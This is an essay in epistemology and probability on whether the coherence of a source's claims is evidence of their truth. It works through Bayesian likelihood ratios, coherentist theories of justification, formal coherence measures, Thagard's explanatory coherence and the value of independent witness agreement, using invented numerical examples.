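# Whether the coherence of a source's claims is evidence of their truth

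## What it means to judge a source by its coherence

Coherence is the degree to which a set of claims fits together. Philosophers have studied it mainly as a possible justification for beliefs, but most people use it to judge claims they cannot check directly. A juror who did not see a robbery, for example, can ask whether a witness's claims agree with each other, with what other witnesses say and with what she already knows. If they do, she will probably take that as a sign that the story is true. This inference can be sound or worthless, depending mostly on how easily a false story would have fitted together too.

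Scientists deciding how far to trust a colleague can start from their own opinions about the subject. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes a novice who has no opinions in the expert's field, or none she trusts enough to use. He compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is, without having any opinion about the crime. But often nobody has made these checks, or they come out the same for both witnesses, and then the juror has little to go on except how well each witness's claims fit together. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggests that the human ability to explicitly weigh coherence serves a social purpose, vetting what other people tell us.

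### Source, report and content

A source is whoever or whatever makes a claim, a report is the act of claiming, and the content is what the source claims. If a witness testifies that John was at the crime scene, the content is that John was there and the report is the witness's saying so. A juror who heard the testimony can be sure that the report was made, but she wants to find out whether its content is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes the two with a notation from the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which each piece of testimony is a pair ⟨E, A⟩, where E is a report that A is true.

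The same claims can reach a hearer from one source or from several. In *Against Coherence*, a review of Olsson's book of the same name, Huemer (2006) imagines a single witness with an improbable and incoherent story. Telling it several times does little to make it more coherent. If several different sources all tell the story, their agreement is impressive. The contents are the same in both cases, so a hearer who recorded only what was claimed, and not who claimed it, could not tell the cases apart.

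Ordinary talk of a story that "adds up" covers three situations, and each has its own ways of going wrong.

Several sources may agree because what they say is true, or because they copied one another, colluded, or all had reason to make the same mistake. Barnett, who studies how a non-expert should combine the opinions of experts, argues that the weight of their agreement depends on whether one should have expected it in advance. If it was certain beforehand that two thinkers, or twenty, would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than the belief of one of them alone.

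A single source may be consistent across several tellings or between the parts of one account. The claims may be true, but the source may also remember what they said last time, have prepared carefully, or sincerely believe something false. Questioning the same source again does not add an independent observation of the event.

A claim may also agree with what the hearer already believes. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) distinguish caution about a speaker from caution about what the speaker says, and they treat checking a claim against background beliefs as the main form of the second. In one of their examples, you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom you trust, tells you he is only 22. Becoming a doctor takes many years of study, so you have reason to doubt Lucy or give up your belief about Gil, but the clash alone does not settle which. If Lucy had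 said 35, her claim would have fitted your beliefs whether or not it was true.

A source's agreement with itself is easily mistaken for agreement between sources or with what one already knows. Two newspapers may carry the same account because both reporters spoke to the same man. A juror may find a witness plausible because his testimony matches an article she read that morning, not realizing that the article was based on an interview with him. She thinks she has checked his testimony against her own knowledge, but she has only compared it with what he told the interviewer.

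### How much a passed test is worth

Probability theory gives an exact account of what a hearer gains when a story passes a test of its coherence. Write H for the hypothesis that the story is true and E for the evidence. The odds of H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false; a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 on winning has a 7/12 chance. Bayes' theorem, which relates the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence to the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, reads:

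P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The bar means "given". The same equation holds with not-H in place of H. Divide the one equation by the other and P(E) cancels, which leaves the rule in its odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the last term, the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. So evidence supports a claim if and only if the evidence is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls this the Weak Likelihood Principle.

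Let E be the event that a story passes a coherence test. In the formula, the strength of this evidence depends only on the rate at which true stories pass and the rate at which false stories pass. Passing is evidence of truth only to the extent that false stories are less likely to pass than true ones, so knowing that nearly all true stories pass is not enough without knowing how often false ones do.

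Passing a coherence test and failing it need not be equally strong evidence. Suppose a detective thinks a witness's description of a getaway van is as likely to be true as false. (All the figures here are invented.) She could ask the witness to describe the van again two weeks later. Suppose 95% of true descriptions come out the same the second time, and so do 60% of false ones, since a person who has made up a green van can usually remember that it was green. Or she could find a second witness, a stranger to the first, and ask what sticker was on the rear window. Most honest people would not have noticed, so suppose the second witness names the same sticker as the first only 30% of the time if the first description is true, and 5% of the time, by luck, if it is false.

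| Test | True accounts that pass | False accounts that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass | Likelihood ratio of a fail | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same witness, asked twice | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 61% | 0.125 | 11% |
| Second witness, same sticker | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% | 0.74 | 42% |

When the witness repeats his story consistently, the detective gets only weak evidence that it is true, but a contradiction is strong evidence that it is false. After one contradiction, it would take five consistent repetitions to bring her back to even odds. Even that figure treats each repetition as independent evidence, and a witness who remembers his story the second time will probably remember it the third. A match with the sticker is strong evidence for the witness, while a failure to match is only weak evidence against him, because true accounts fail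 this test most of the time.

Medical tests have the same structure. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick patients who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity. Asking the witness twice has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%, which is lower than most physicians would want.

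The starting odds matter as well, so an improbable story can pass a good test and remain improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a randomly chosen American alive on January 1, 2000, whose chance of dying during that year was about 0.87%. Learning that the person was 75 or older has a likelihood ratio of about 10, since that age group made up 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who survived. This is better evidence than either of the detective's tests can give in a witness's favour, yet it raises the chance of death only to 8.2%.

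The pass rate of false accounts is usually the hardest number in the formula to know, and it depends a great deal on the source. In an example from Goldman, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of the passing cars. Then you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions fit together as well as they did before, but someone inventing cars could have produced an equally coherent list. The likelihood ratio has therefore fallen to about 1, and the coherence of the descriptions is no longer evidence that they are true.

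Sources also adapt to the test. Mercier suggests that people check their own beliefs for coherence so that others are less likely to catch them in an inconsistency. Sperber and colleagues point out that a hearer who relies on coherence with her own beliefs gives speakers a way to deceive her. Both habits make false accounts more likely to pass. If rehearsal makes false accounts pass as often as true ones, the test is useless. If false accounts pass more often, because honest people forget things and correct themselves while liars have rehearsed, then coherence is evidence against an account.

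### Coherence as a theory of justification

The detective uses coherence as one piece of evidence among others, but some philosophers give it a much larger role. Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by how they cohere with other beliefs. The standard argument for it starts from the regress of reasons. For example, Lucy believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam. Her reasons are her beliefs about how well she has prepared and how she did on earlier exams. Those beliefs need reasons too, and so do the reasons for them.

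Bonjour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, lists four ways such a chain of justification could turn out. It could stop at beliefs that have no justification, in which case everything rests on something arbitrary. It could go on forever, which seems to require that an ordinary person hold infinitely many beliefs. It could circle back on itself, but then a belief would apparently need to be justified before it could get its justification. Or, as foundationalists hold, it could end in beliefs whose justification does not come from other empirical beliefs. In the tradition that goes back to Descartes, these foundations are self-evident truths, but foundationalism requires only that some beliefs have adequate support of their own.

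BonJour doubted that any version of foundationalism would work, and in his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* he returned to the idea that beliefs justify one another, but denied that this makes justification circular. On his view, as Hauptli (2013) describes it in *Lectures on BonJour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, justification looks linear only because everyday arguments soon reach premises that nobody present disputes. A person's beliefs in fact support one another. The entire system is justified in the primary sense, by its coherence, and a single belief is justified by belonging to the system. This stops the regress, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a belief might be the one misfit in an otherwise strikingly coherent system, and it is hard to see why mere membership should justify that belief.

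The more damaging objection is that beliefs can cohere without any contact with the world. *Lecture 17*, a 2025 handout for a university course in epistemology, illustrates this with an invented character, Magic Feldman, who has exactly the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson and exactly the experiences of the epistemologist Richard Feldman. If Johnson's beliefs cohere perfectly, so do Magic Feldman's, and the coherentist standard then has the absurd result that all of them are fully justified (*Lecture 17*, 2025). BonJour had tried to secure contact with the world by requiring that a system include spontaneous beliefs, such as perceptual ones, which the system itself rates as likely to be true. Twelve years after the book, in *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) gave this up. He conceded that a coherentist can only check whether the system contains the belief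 that such input occurs, and that any number of rival systems could contain that belief too.

He still thought that the correct theory would have a large coherentist component. One candidate is weak foundationalism, on which some beliefs start with a little warrant of their own, too little for knowledge, and coherence among them adds more. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis held a similar view in 1946, though Lewis and BonJour disagree about whether witnesses must each have some credibility before their agreement can count as evidence. A juror doesn't need pure coherentism. She can grant the witness some initial credibility because he was in the street with his eyes open, and then ask how much the coherence of his story adds.

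She also need not think that truth consists in coherence. That is a separate doctrine, the coherence theory of truth, and most modern coherentists about justification do not hold it. The idealist philosopher Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that coherentists about justification should hold it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, he reasoned that if truth consisted in correspondence to objective facts, coherence with a set of beliefs would not be a test of truth. Because he took coherence to be the test, he concluded that truth must be coherence.

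The argument works only if a test has to be infallible. A smoke alarm is a useful test for fire because it rings more often when there is a fire than when there isn't, even though fire does not consist in the ringing of alarms. A follower of Blanshard could reply that we know this about alarms because people have checked for fires, whereas nobody can check a whole body of beliefs against something outside it. According to the encyclopedia article *Coherence Theory of Truth*, some coherence theorists have claimed that coherence is the only criterion we have for statements about the past.

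This is partly right, because we can't learn how often false stories are coherent unless someone has found out by other means that some of them were false. But other means are sometimes available, even for past events. A camera over the shop door recorded the van. The coherentist will say that the recording is one more item that has to fit with the rest. That is true, but the camera would have recorded something different if the van had been different, however well the witness told his story.

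## Choosing what to check: consistency, probabilities, mutual support or explanation

A detective who asks a witness to describe a van twice only has to check whether the descriptions match. But most stories contain many different claims, and saying that such a story fits together can mean several things. The claims may be logically consistent, meaning that they could all be true at once. If the source attaches probabilities to the claims, they may be probabilistically coherent, meaning that those probabilities satisfy the rules of probability. The claims may support one another, so that each is more probable if the others are true. Or they may explain one another and the evidence, leaving little unexplained. A story can pass one of these checks and fail another, and some take far more work than others.

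### Logical consistency

Suppose a witness claims that Jane is taller than Martha, that Martha is taller than Karen, and that Karen is taller than Jane. Any two of these claims could be true together, but all three could not. So comparing a witness's statements two at a time isn't enough to show that they are consistent. The surest method is a truth table, which lists every way the basic claims could be true or false. If no row makes the whole story true, the story is inconsistent. A table for ten basic claims has 1,024 rows, and a table for thirty has more than a billion. In practice, people look for contradictions without a table and may miss some.

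An inconsistency proves that at least one claim is false, though not which one, but consistency proves very little. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, repeat two examples from BonJour. One set of claims is that all ravens are black, that this bird is a raven and that this bird is black. The other is that this chair is brown, that electrons are negatively charged and that today is Thursday. Both sets are consistent, but the second is consistent only because its claims are unrelated.

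Some inconsistencies are no reason to distrust a source. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, considers an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes, and says in the preface, that this one contains a false statement. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable. Makinson tentatively concluded that each belief is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted the perhaps unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change his beliefs to have a rational set. It is hard to see which he should change, because he doesn't know where the mistakes are, and dropping the admission in the preface would make him consistent by ignoring good evidence.

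The author's position looks less strange when stated in probabilities. Suppose the book contains 300 statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author can therefore be 99% confident of each statement and about 95% confident that the book contains a mistake, without breaking any rule of probability.

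An inconsistency is worse the fewer claims it takes to produce it. If some claims can't all be true, their individual chances of being false must add up to at least 100%. So when two claims contradict each other, at least one has a 50% or higher chance of being false, and with the three claims about height, at least one has a one-in-three or higher chance. The author's 300 statements and his preface make 301 claims, and each could still be more than 99% likely to be true. A juror should therefore worry about a witness who contradicts himself in two sentences, but not about one who says he has probably got some detail wrong.

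### Probabilistic coherence

The phrase "probabilistic coherence" has two meanings. In standard Bayesian theories, a person's probabilities are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that philosophers who study coherentism also use the phrase for the agreement or mutual support between claims, which they measure with probabilities. Using "probabilistic coherence" only for the first meaning and "mutual support" for the second reduces confusion.

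The usual way to show what is wrong with incoherent probabilities is to bet against them. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Olsson, 2018) describes the betting interpretation of probability, on which assigning a probability to a claim means being willing to accept certain bets on it. Suppose a political commentator gives a 30% chance that a minister will resign this year, and a 45% chance that the minister will resign this year because of a scandal about a loan. He should then be willing to sell you a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the minister resigns, and to buy one from you for $45 that pays $100 if the minister resigns over the loan. If you make both trades with him, he loses at least $15 whether or not the minister resigns.

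| What the minister does | Ticket the commentator bought | Ticket the commentator sold | His total, with the $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigns over the loan | +$100 | −$100 | −$15 |
| Resigns for another reason | $0 | −$100 | −$115 |
| Stays in office | $0 | $0 | −$15 |

The commentator loses money whatever the minister does. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book, and a person whose probabilities obey the rules is safe from it. A real commentator might refuse to bet, but his numbers would still be wrong, because every case in which the minister resigns over the loan is a case in which he resigns. He may have made the mistake because the loan gives the minister a reason to resign, which makes the story easier to imagine, but adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable.

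This check is useful to a novice because she can find the mistake without knowing anything about politics. But it only exposes probabilities that conflict with each other. Someone who gives a 90% chance that the earth is flat and a 10% chance that it isn't passes. The check also requires a source who states probabilities, and most witnesses don't. When a source claims to be certain of everything, the check becomes a test of logical consistency, since nobody can coherently assign a probability of 1 to each of the three claims about Jane, Martha and Karen.

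### Mutual support

The claims about the chair, the electrons and Thursday can pass both checks, but they don't hang together. The British philosopher A. C. Ewing proposed in 1934 that in a coherent set each claim must also follow logically from the rest. Hardly any real story meets this standard. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John was at the scene of a robbery, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum of money the next day. These claims fit together well, although none follows from the other two.

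C. I. Lewis replaced logical implication with probability. He called a set of claims congruent if each claim becomes more probable when one assumes all the others:

P(claim | all the other claims) > P(claim)

John's gun and his bank deposit make it more likely that he was at the scene, so his story can pass. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) gives an example that also passes but shouldn't. In a certain town, all the students and only the students like to party, all the octogenarians and only the octogenarians watch birds, and very few people are both students and octogenarians. A witness could make four claims about a murder suspect: he is a student, he likes to party, he is an octogenarian and he watches birds. Each claim is certain given the other three, because being a student always goes with liking to party, and being an octogenarian always goes with watching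 birds. The set is therefore congruent, even though the first two claims make the last two very unlikely.

Lewis's definition also gives only a yes or a no, and later philosophers wanted a coherence measure, a formula that gives a set of claims a degree of coherence based on the probabilities of their contents. Tomoji Shogenji proposed this one in 1999:

Shogenji(A, B) = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

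The denominator is the probability that both claims would have if they were independent. A score above 1 therefore means that the claims support each other, and a score below 1 means that they count against each other. David Glass and Erik Olsson independently proposed another formula in 2002:

Glass-Olsson(A, B) = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

The Glass-Olsson measure gives the overlap between two claims by dividing the probability that both are true by the probability that at least one is. It ranges from 0, when the claims have no overlap, to 1, when they coincide. For more than two claims, both the Glass-Olsson formula and Shogenji's start with the probability that all are true. Shogenji's divides this by the product of the claims' separate probabilities, and Glass-Olsson divides it by the probability that at least one is true.

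Branden Fitelson's 2003 measure scores a set of claims by how strongly they support one another. It calculates how strongly B supports A by comparing how probable B is when A is true with how probable B is when A is false. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no support. For two claims, the score is the average of the support in each direction. For larger sets, the average also includes the support that groups of claims give.

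Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, describe a case in which the formulas disagree. Two independent witnesses report on a party. One says that Mr A was there and the other says that Ms B was. In one version of the case, A goes to 90% of such parties, and B, who tends to avoid him, goes with a probability of 60% if he is there and 90% if he isn't. In the other version, A has only a 10% chance of going, and B enjoys his company, so her chance of going is 50% if he is there and 10% if he isn't. The scores follow from these numbers:

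| | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | P(A or B) | Shogenji | Glass-Olsson | Fitelson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B avoids A | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.13 |
| B likes A's company | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 3.57 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

The reports fit together better on the Glass-Olsson measure when B avoids A, but the score is high in that case only because both guests go to most parties anyway. The reports fit together much better when B likes A's company on the other two measures. Hartmann and Trpin think the reports clearly fit better when B likes A, and they use the case to argue for their own measure.

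The town with the birdwatching octogenarians, however, supports the Glass-Olsson measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 1,000 possible suspects, of whom 100 are students, 100 are octogenarians and two are both. All four claims are true of two people in 1,000, so the Shogenji score is 0.002 divided by 0.1 to the fourth power, which is 20. That is high for a story whose two halves hardly ever go together. The Glass-Olsson score is 2/198, or about 0.01, which seems much more accurate.

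Olsson suggested that the Glass-Olsson formula may measure how far claims agree, and the Shogenji formula how striking their agreement is. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects and two witnesses both name John. The Shogenji score is 100. If both witnesses say only that it was John, Paul or Mary, the score drops to about 33. If instead a third witness also names John, it rises to 10,000. The Glass-Olsson score is 1 in all three cases because the agreement is complete. I would keep both formulas, since a juror can ask whether the witnesses agree and also whether they agree on anything specific.

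Adding a claim can make a story more coherent. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety lives on the ground" fit together poorly until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. But the Glass-Olsson score cannot rise when a claim is added because, as Hartmann and Trpin explain, an extra claim can never raise the probability that all the claims are true or lower the probability that at least one is.

A check for mutual support can expose a story whose parts are unrelated or work against each other. The difficulty is mostly in estimating the probabilities. To score the story about John, a juror would have to estimate how likely he was to own that type of gun, to deposit that much money and to be at the scene, and then how likely all three were together. Measures that look at groups of claims need far more estimates. Comparing every group with every other group that shares no claims with it takes 12 comparisons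 for three claims and 57,002 for ten. A high score does not by itself show that a story is probably true.

### Explanatory coherence

Wet pavements and open umbrellas make each other more probable, but neither explains the other. Rain explains both. Many people would say that a story only really makes sense once it includes something like the rain, and BonJour's account of coherence in his 1985 book leaves room for this. He gave five criteria:

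1. A system of beliefs is coherent only if it is logically consistent.
2. It is more coherent the more probabilistically consistent it is. Believing something while also believing that it is very improbable would count against a system.
3. Inferential connections between the beliefs make it more coherent, and more so the more numerous and the stronger they are.
4. It is less coherent if it splits into parts with few connections between them.
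5. Unexplained anomalies make it less coherent.

Makinson's author fails the first criterion outright, however well the rest of his book fits together. The other criteria are matters of degree, and BonJour didn't say how to combine them. If one story has more connections and another has fewer anomalies, his list doesn't determine which is more coherent. The third criterion also favours long stories, since more beliefs allow more connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs.

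The philosopher Paul Thagard made explanation central and wrote rules precise enough for a computer. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, lists seven principles:

1. Symmetry: if one claim coheres with another, the other coheres with it.
2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
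3. Analogy: similar hypotheses that explain similar things cohere.
4. Data priority: reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
5. Contradiction: claims that contradict each other "incohere", or resist fitting together.
6. Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same thing incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together.
7. Acceptability: how acceptable a claim is depends on how it coheres with the rest. A hypothesis that explains only a few of the relevant observations loses acceptability if many of the others remain unexplained.

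Hypotheses can compete even when they are logically consistent. A meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have helped to kill the dinosaurs, but Thagard notes that scientists treat them as rival explanations. Data priority gives observations some initial credibility because experience shows that observations of certain kinds are usually true, though a person can still reject one that fits badly with everything else. Since this initial credibility doesn't come from coherence, Thagard's theory is a form of weak foundationalism.

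Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, turned such principles into a problem that one can solve by counting points. You accept some claims and reject the others. Each link between two claims is worth its own number of points, which you get by accepting both or rejecting both if the claims cohere, and by accepting only one if they incohere. The best division has the most points.

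Suppose a museum guard reports that a painting is missing and that someone turned off the alarm with the correct code. One hypothesis is that the caretaker stole the painting, which would explain both observations. The other is that a burglar from outside stole it, which would explain the missing painting but not the code. Thagard and Verbeurgt use a network of this shape, though the museum and the points are invented. Let each of the three explanatory links be worth 1 point, the rivalry between the hypotheses 2 points, and each accepted observation 1 point. If you accept both observations, four divisions remain:

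| Caretaker | Burglar | Explanatory links | Rivalry | Observations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Reject | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Reject | Accept | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Accept | Accept | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Reject | Reject | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The other twelve divisions reject at least one observation, and none of them scores more than 5. The caretaker hypothesis wins by only one point, and the result depends on the weights. If the rivalry were worth 1 point instead of 2, accepting both hypotheses would tie for first. If the caretaker gave the burglar the code, the two hypotheses would explain the theft together, and by Thagard's sixth principle they would no longer be rivals.

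The points for observations matter even more. Without them, the winning division scores 4, and so does its mirror image, in which the burglar stole the painting, nobody turned off the alarm and the painting isn't missing. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) point out in *Chapter 6* of an online textbook that this holds for every problem of this kind. Swapping everything you accept with everything you reject leaves the points for each link unchanged, so something other than the links has to favour the observations.

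This check can expose evidence that a story leaves unexplained, or a rival hypothesis that explains more. But the basic version compares claims only in pairs, so it can miss things that a simpler check would catch, such as the problem with the heights of Jane, Martha and Karen. Someone also has to decide what explains what, and how much weight to give each link. ECHO, Thagard's computer program, gives links between coherent claims a default strength of 0.04 and links between incoherent ones −0.06. Thagard chose these values because they tend to make the program settle quickly, so they are not estimates of anything in the world.

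The amount of counting also grows very fast. Four claims allow 16 divisions, but 100 claims allow about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for solving it exactly would also give efficient methods for a large family of problems that have no known ones. They offer a faster method guaranteed to reach at least 87.8% of the best possible score. But Blokpoel and van Rooij warn that a division with nearly the best score can accept quite different claims from the best division. In the museum example, blaming the burglar instead of the caretaker scores 5 points out of 6.

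The quickest method is to accept or reject each claim in turn and never reconsider. Thagard and Verbeurgt found that the result depends heavily on the order of the claims, and they suspect that people with limited attention and memory sometimes reason this way. A detective who thought of the burglar first might accept that hypothesis and then reject the caretaker as its rival, even though the caretaker explains the alarm as well.

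## Working out how much agreement between sources should count

Coherence measures compare only what sources claim, so they give two witnesses the same score whether they saw a robbery separately or agreed on a story beforehand. To judge what the agreement is worth, a juror also has to ask how the reports came about. C. I. Lewis set out the basic argument for the value of independent agreement in his 1946 book *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation*. In his example, several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. One report may do little to confirm the story, which may have been improbable to begin with. But if the witnesses were all wrong, they would be very unlikely to tell the same story, because there are a great many false stories they could tell. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis compares this to repeatedly drawing one marble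 from a very large number and getting the only white one each time.

### Two witnesses and a hundred suspects

Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects for a robbery. Each witness names the robber 30% of the time, and their mistakes spread evenly over the other 99 suspects. A witness called Anna names John. If John is the robber, the chance that she would name him was 30%. If someone else is, it was 70% divided by 99, or about 0.7%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 42.4. John's odds of being the robber started at 1 to 99, so they are now:

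(1/99) × 42.4 ≈ 0.43, a probability of 30%

Then Ben, who has never met Anna, also names John:

0.43 × 42.4 ≈ 18.2, a probability of 95%

Each witness is right less than a third of the time, but when both name John, the chance that he is innocent is only 5%. If a third witness also named him, that chance would fall to about 0.1%.

This strength comes mostly from the number of wrong answers available. With 10 suspects instead of 100, Anna's and Ben's reports would make the probability that John did it 62%. With two suspects, a witness who is right 30% of the time would name the innocent one 70% of the time, so a report naming John would be evidence that he didn't do it.

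The mistakes also have to spread evenly, and real mistakes often don't. Suppose John's photograph has been in the local newspaper, so that 7% of witnesses name him when someone else is the robber. The likelihood ratio of each report drops to about 4.3, and two agreeing reports give only a 16% probability that John is the robber, although Anna and Ben still haven't influenced each other. Roche makes a similar point about liars in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*. If they all have a strong reason to accuse the same person, their agreement is unsurprising even without collusion.

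### Independence and copying

Multiplying by 42.4 twice is legitimate only if the reports are conditionally independent. This means that once it is fixed whether the claim is true, one report makes the other neither more nor less likely. Let A be the claim that John did it, and let E₁ and E₂ be Anna's and Ben's reports that he did:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A)

Anna's report can still help us predict Ben's. It raises the chance that Ben will name John from 1% to 9.5%, because it makes it more likely that John did it, and Ben has some tendency to name whoever did it. Olsson warns against confusing conditional independence with the absence of any such connection. He also distinguishes it from independence between the contents of the reports. If independent witnesses had to make unrelated claims, they could never agree.

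If Ben repeats whatever Anna says, then once she names John, he will too, whether or not John did it. His report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability that John did it stays at 30%. Lewis saw that if copied agreement counted as evidence, unreliable witnesses could produce evidence for a claim by getting together and making their stories match.

Often a juror can't tell whether Ben copied. Olsson writes that a tiny influence of one report on another doesn't entirely cancel the effect of their agreement. This is true, but a fairly small chance of outright copying can cancel a lot of it:

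| Chance that Ben copied Anna | Probability that John did it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 100% | 30% |

If John is innocent, Ben would independently name him only 0.7% of the time. So even if the chance of copying is only 10%, copying is a much more likely explanation of a false match than coincidence. The same problem arises with witnesses who have talked to each other, documents checked against samples made by the same forger, and AI models that share errors.

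### Witnesses with no credibility of their own

Lewis thought that each report must have some credibility before agreement can add to it. He argued that if our apparent memories carried no presumption of truth, no amount of agreement among them would make them credible. BonJour disagreed in his 1985 book, claiming that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He argued that as long as the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will eventually leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if all of them are habitual liars. If Lewis is right, coherentists have to accept weak foundationalism.

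According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huemer gave the first proof against BonJour in 1997, for two witnesses who make the same claim. Olsson extended it in 2002 to witnesses who make different claims, for example that Robert has a gun and that Robert is a professional criminal. The proof takes a report to have no individual credibility if it leaves the probability of its content unchanged, so that P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A). For two witnesses who both assert A, it has three steps:

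1. By Bayes' theorem, P(A | E₁) can equal P(A) only if P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁). The same reasoning for not-A gives P(E₁ | not-A) = P(E₁). Anna's report is therefore equally likely whether A is true or false, and its likelihood ratio is 1. So is the ratio of Ben's.
2. Because the reports are conditionally independent, the likelihood ratio of both together is the product of their separate ratios.
3. That product is 1 × 1 = 1, so P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A).

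Suppose there are 100 suspects and each witness draws a name from a hat. Each witness is right 1% of the time and has no individual credibility. The chance that two of them both name John is one in 10,000, but it is the same whether or not John did it, so their agreement is no evidence against him. Even a thousand such reports would leave the probability of his guilt unchanged.

Roche describes an argument by Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji that truth-telling explains the agreement no better than lying does when the witnesses have no individual credibility. Suppose there are ten suspects, and each witness either always tells the truth or always lies, with liars choosing at random among the nine wrong names. Such a witness has no individual credibility only if he is nine times more likely to be a liar than a truth-teller. Now three witnesses name Smith. If Smith is innocent, they must all be liars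 who happened to choose him, which has a probability of 0.9³ × (1/9)³, or one in 1,000. If Smith is guilty, they must all be truth-tellers, which has a probability of 0.1³, also one in 1,000, so their agreement is equally likely whether or not he is guilty.

### Replies to the proof

BonJour's defenders accept the mathematics and question whether it describes what he meant. Roche thinks that by a witness with no credibility BonJour meant one whose report has a 50% chance of being true, and by negative credibility a chance below 50%. On this reading Anna and Ben have negative credibility, and BonJour was right that their agreement can make them believable. The table gives the probability that John did it after different numbers of independent witnesses have named him, again with 100 suspects:

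| How often each witness is right | One report | Two reports | Three reports | Four reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 95% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 22% | 59% | 88% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Four witnesses who are each right only 5% of the time are probably right when they agree. BonJour's remark about habitual liars fits this reading, since he says their reports are much more likely to be false than true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "lacking credibility" does not usually mean this, and that it may be more charitable not to attribute this meaning to BonJour. Roche himself mentions the odd consequence that anyone who states a logical truth counts as a credible witness to it.

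If Roche is right, BonJour and Lewis may not have disagreed about witnesses, because a witness who is right 5% of the time does have some credibility in the sense used in the proof. Roche argues that coherentists can accept this. He adapts BonJour's example of Norman, a highly reliable clairvoyant. Norman's belief that the President is in New York makes it more probable that the President is there. But if Norman has no reason to trust his clairvoyance, a coherentist can still say his belief is unjustified.

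Huemer came to reject his own earlier refutation. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he argues that conditional independence demands more than is needed to rule out copying. It is enough that, once Anna has named John, Ben is more likely to name him if he did it than if he didn't:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, not-A)

In *Weak bayesian coherentism* (2007), Huemer had already derived a general condition under which agreement between sources counts as evidence even if no source is credible individually. An invented case shows how this can happen. Two bystanders know the colour of a van but let coins decide what they say. If the van was green, they toss one coin between them, and both say "green" if it lands heads. If it wasn't green, each tosses a separate coin and says "green" if it lands heads. Each bystander says "green" half the time whatever the colour, so one report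 alone is no evidence of the colour. But both say "green" half the time if the van was green and a quarter of the time if it wasn't, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2. Lewis's definition of independence covered only the case in which the claim is false, and the bystanders satisfy it because they toss separate coins in that case. On that definition, Lewis was wrong to deny that individually worthless reports can be evidence together.

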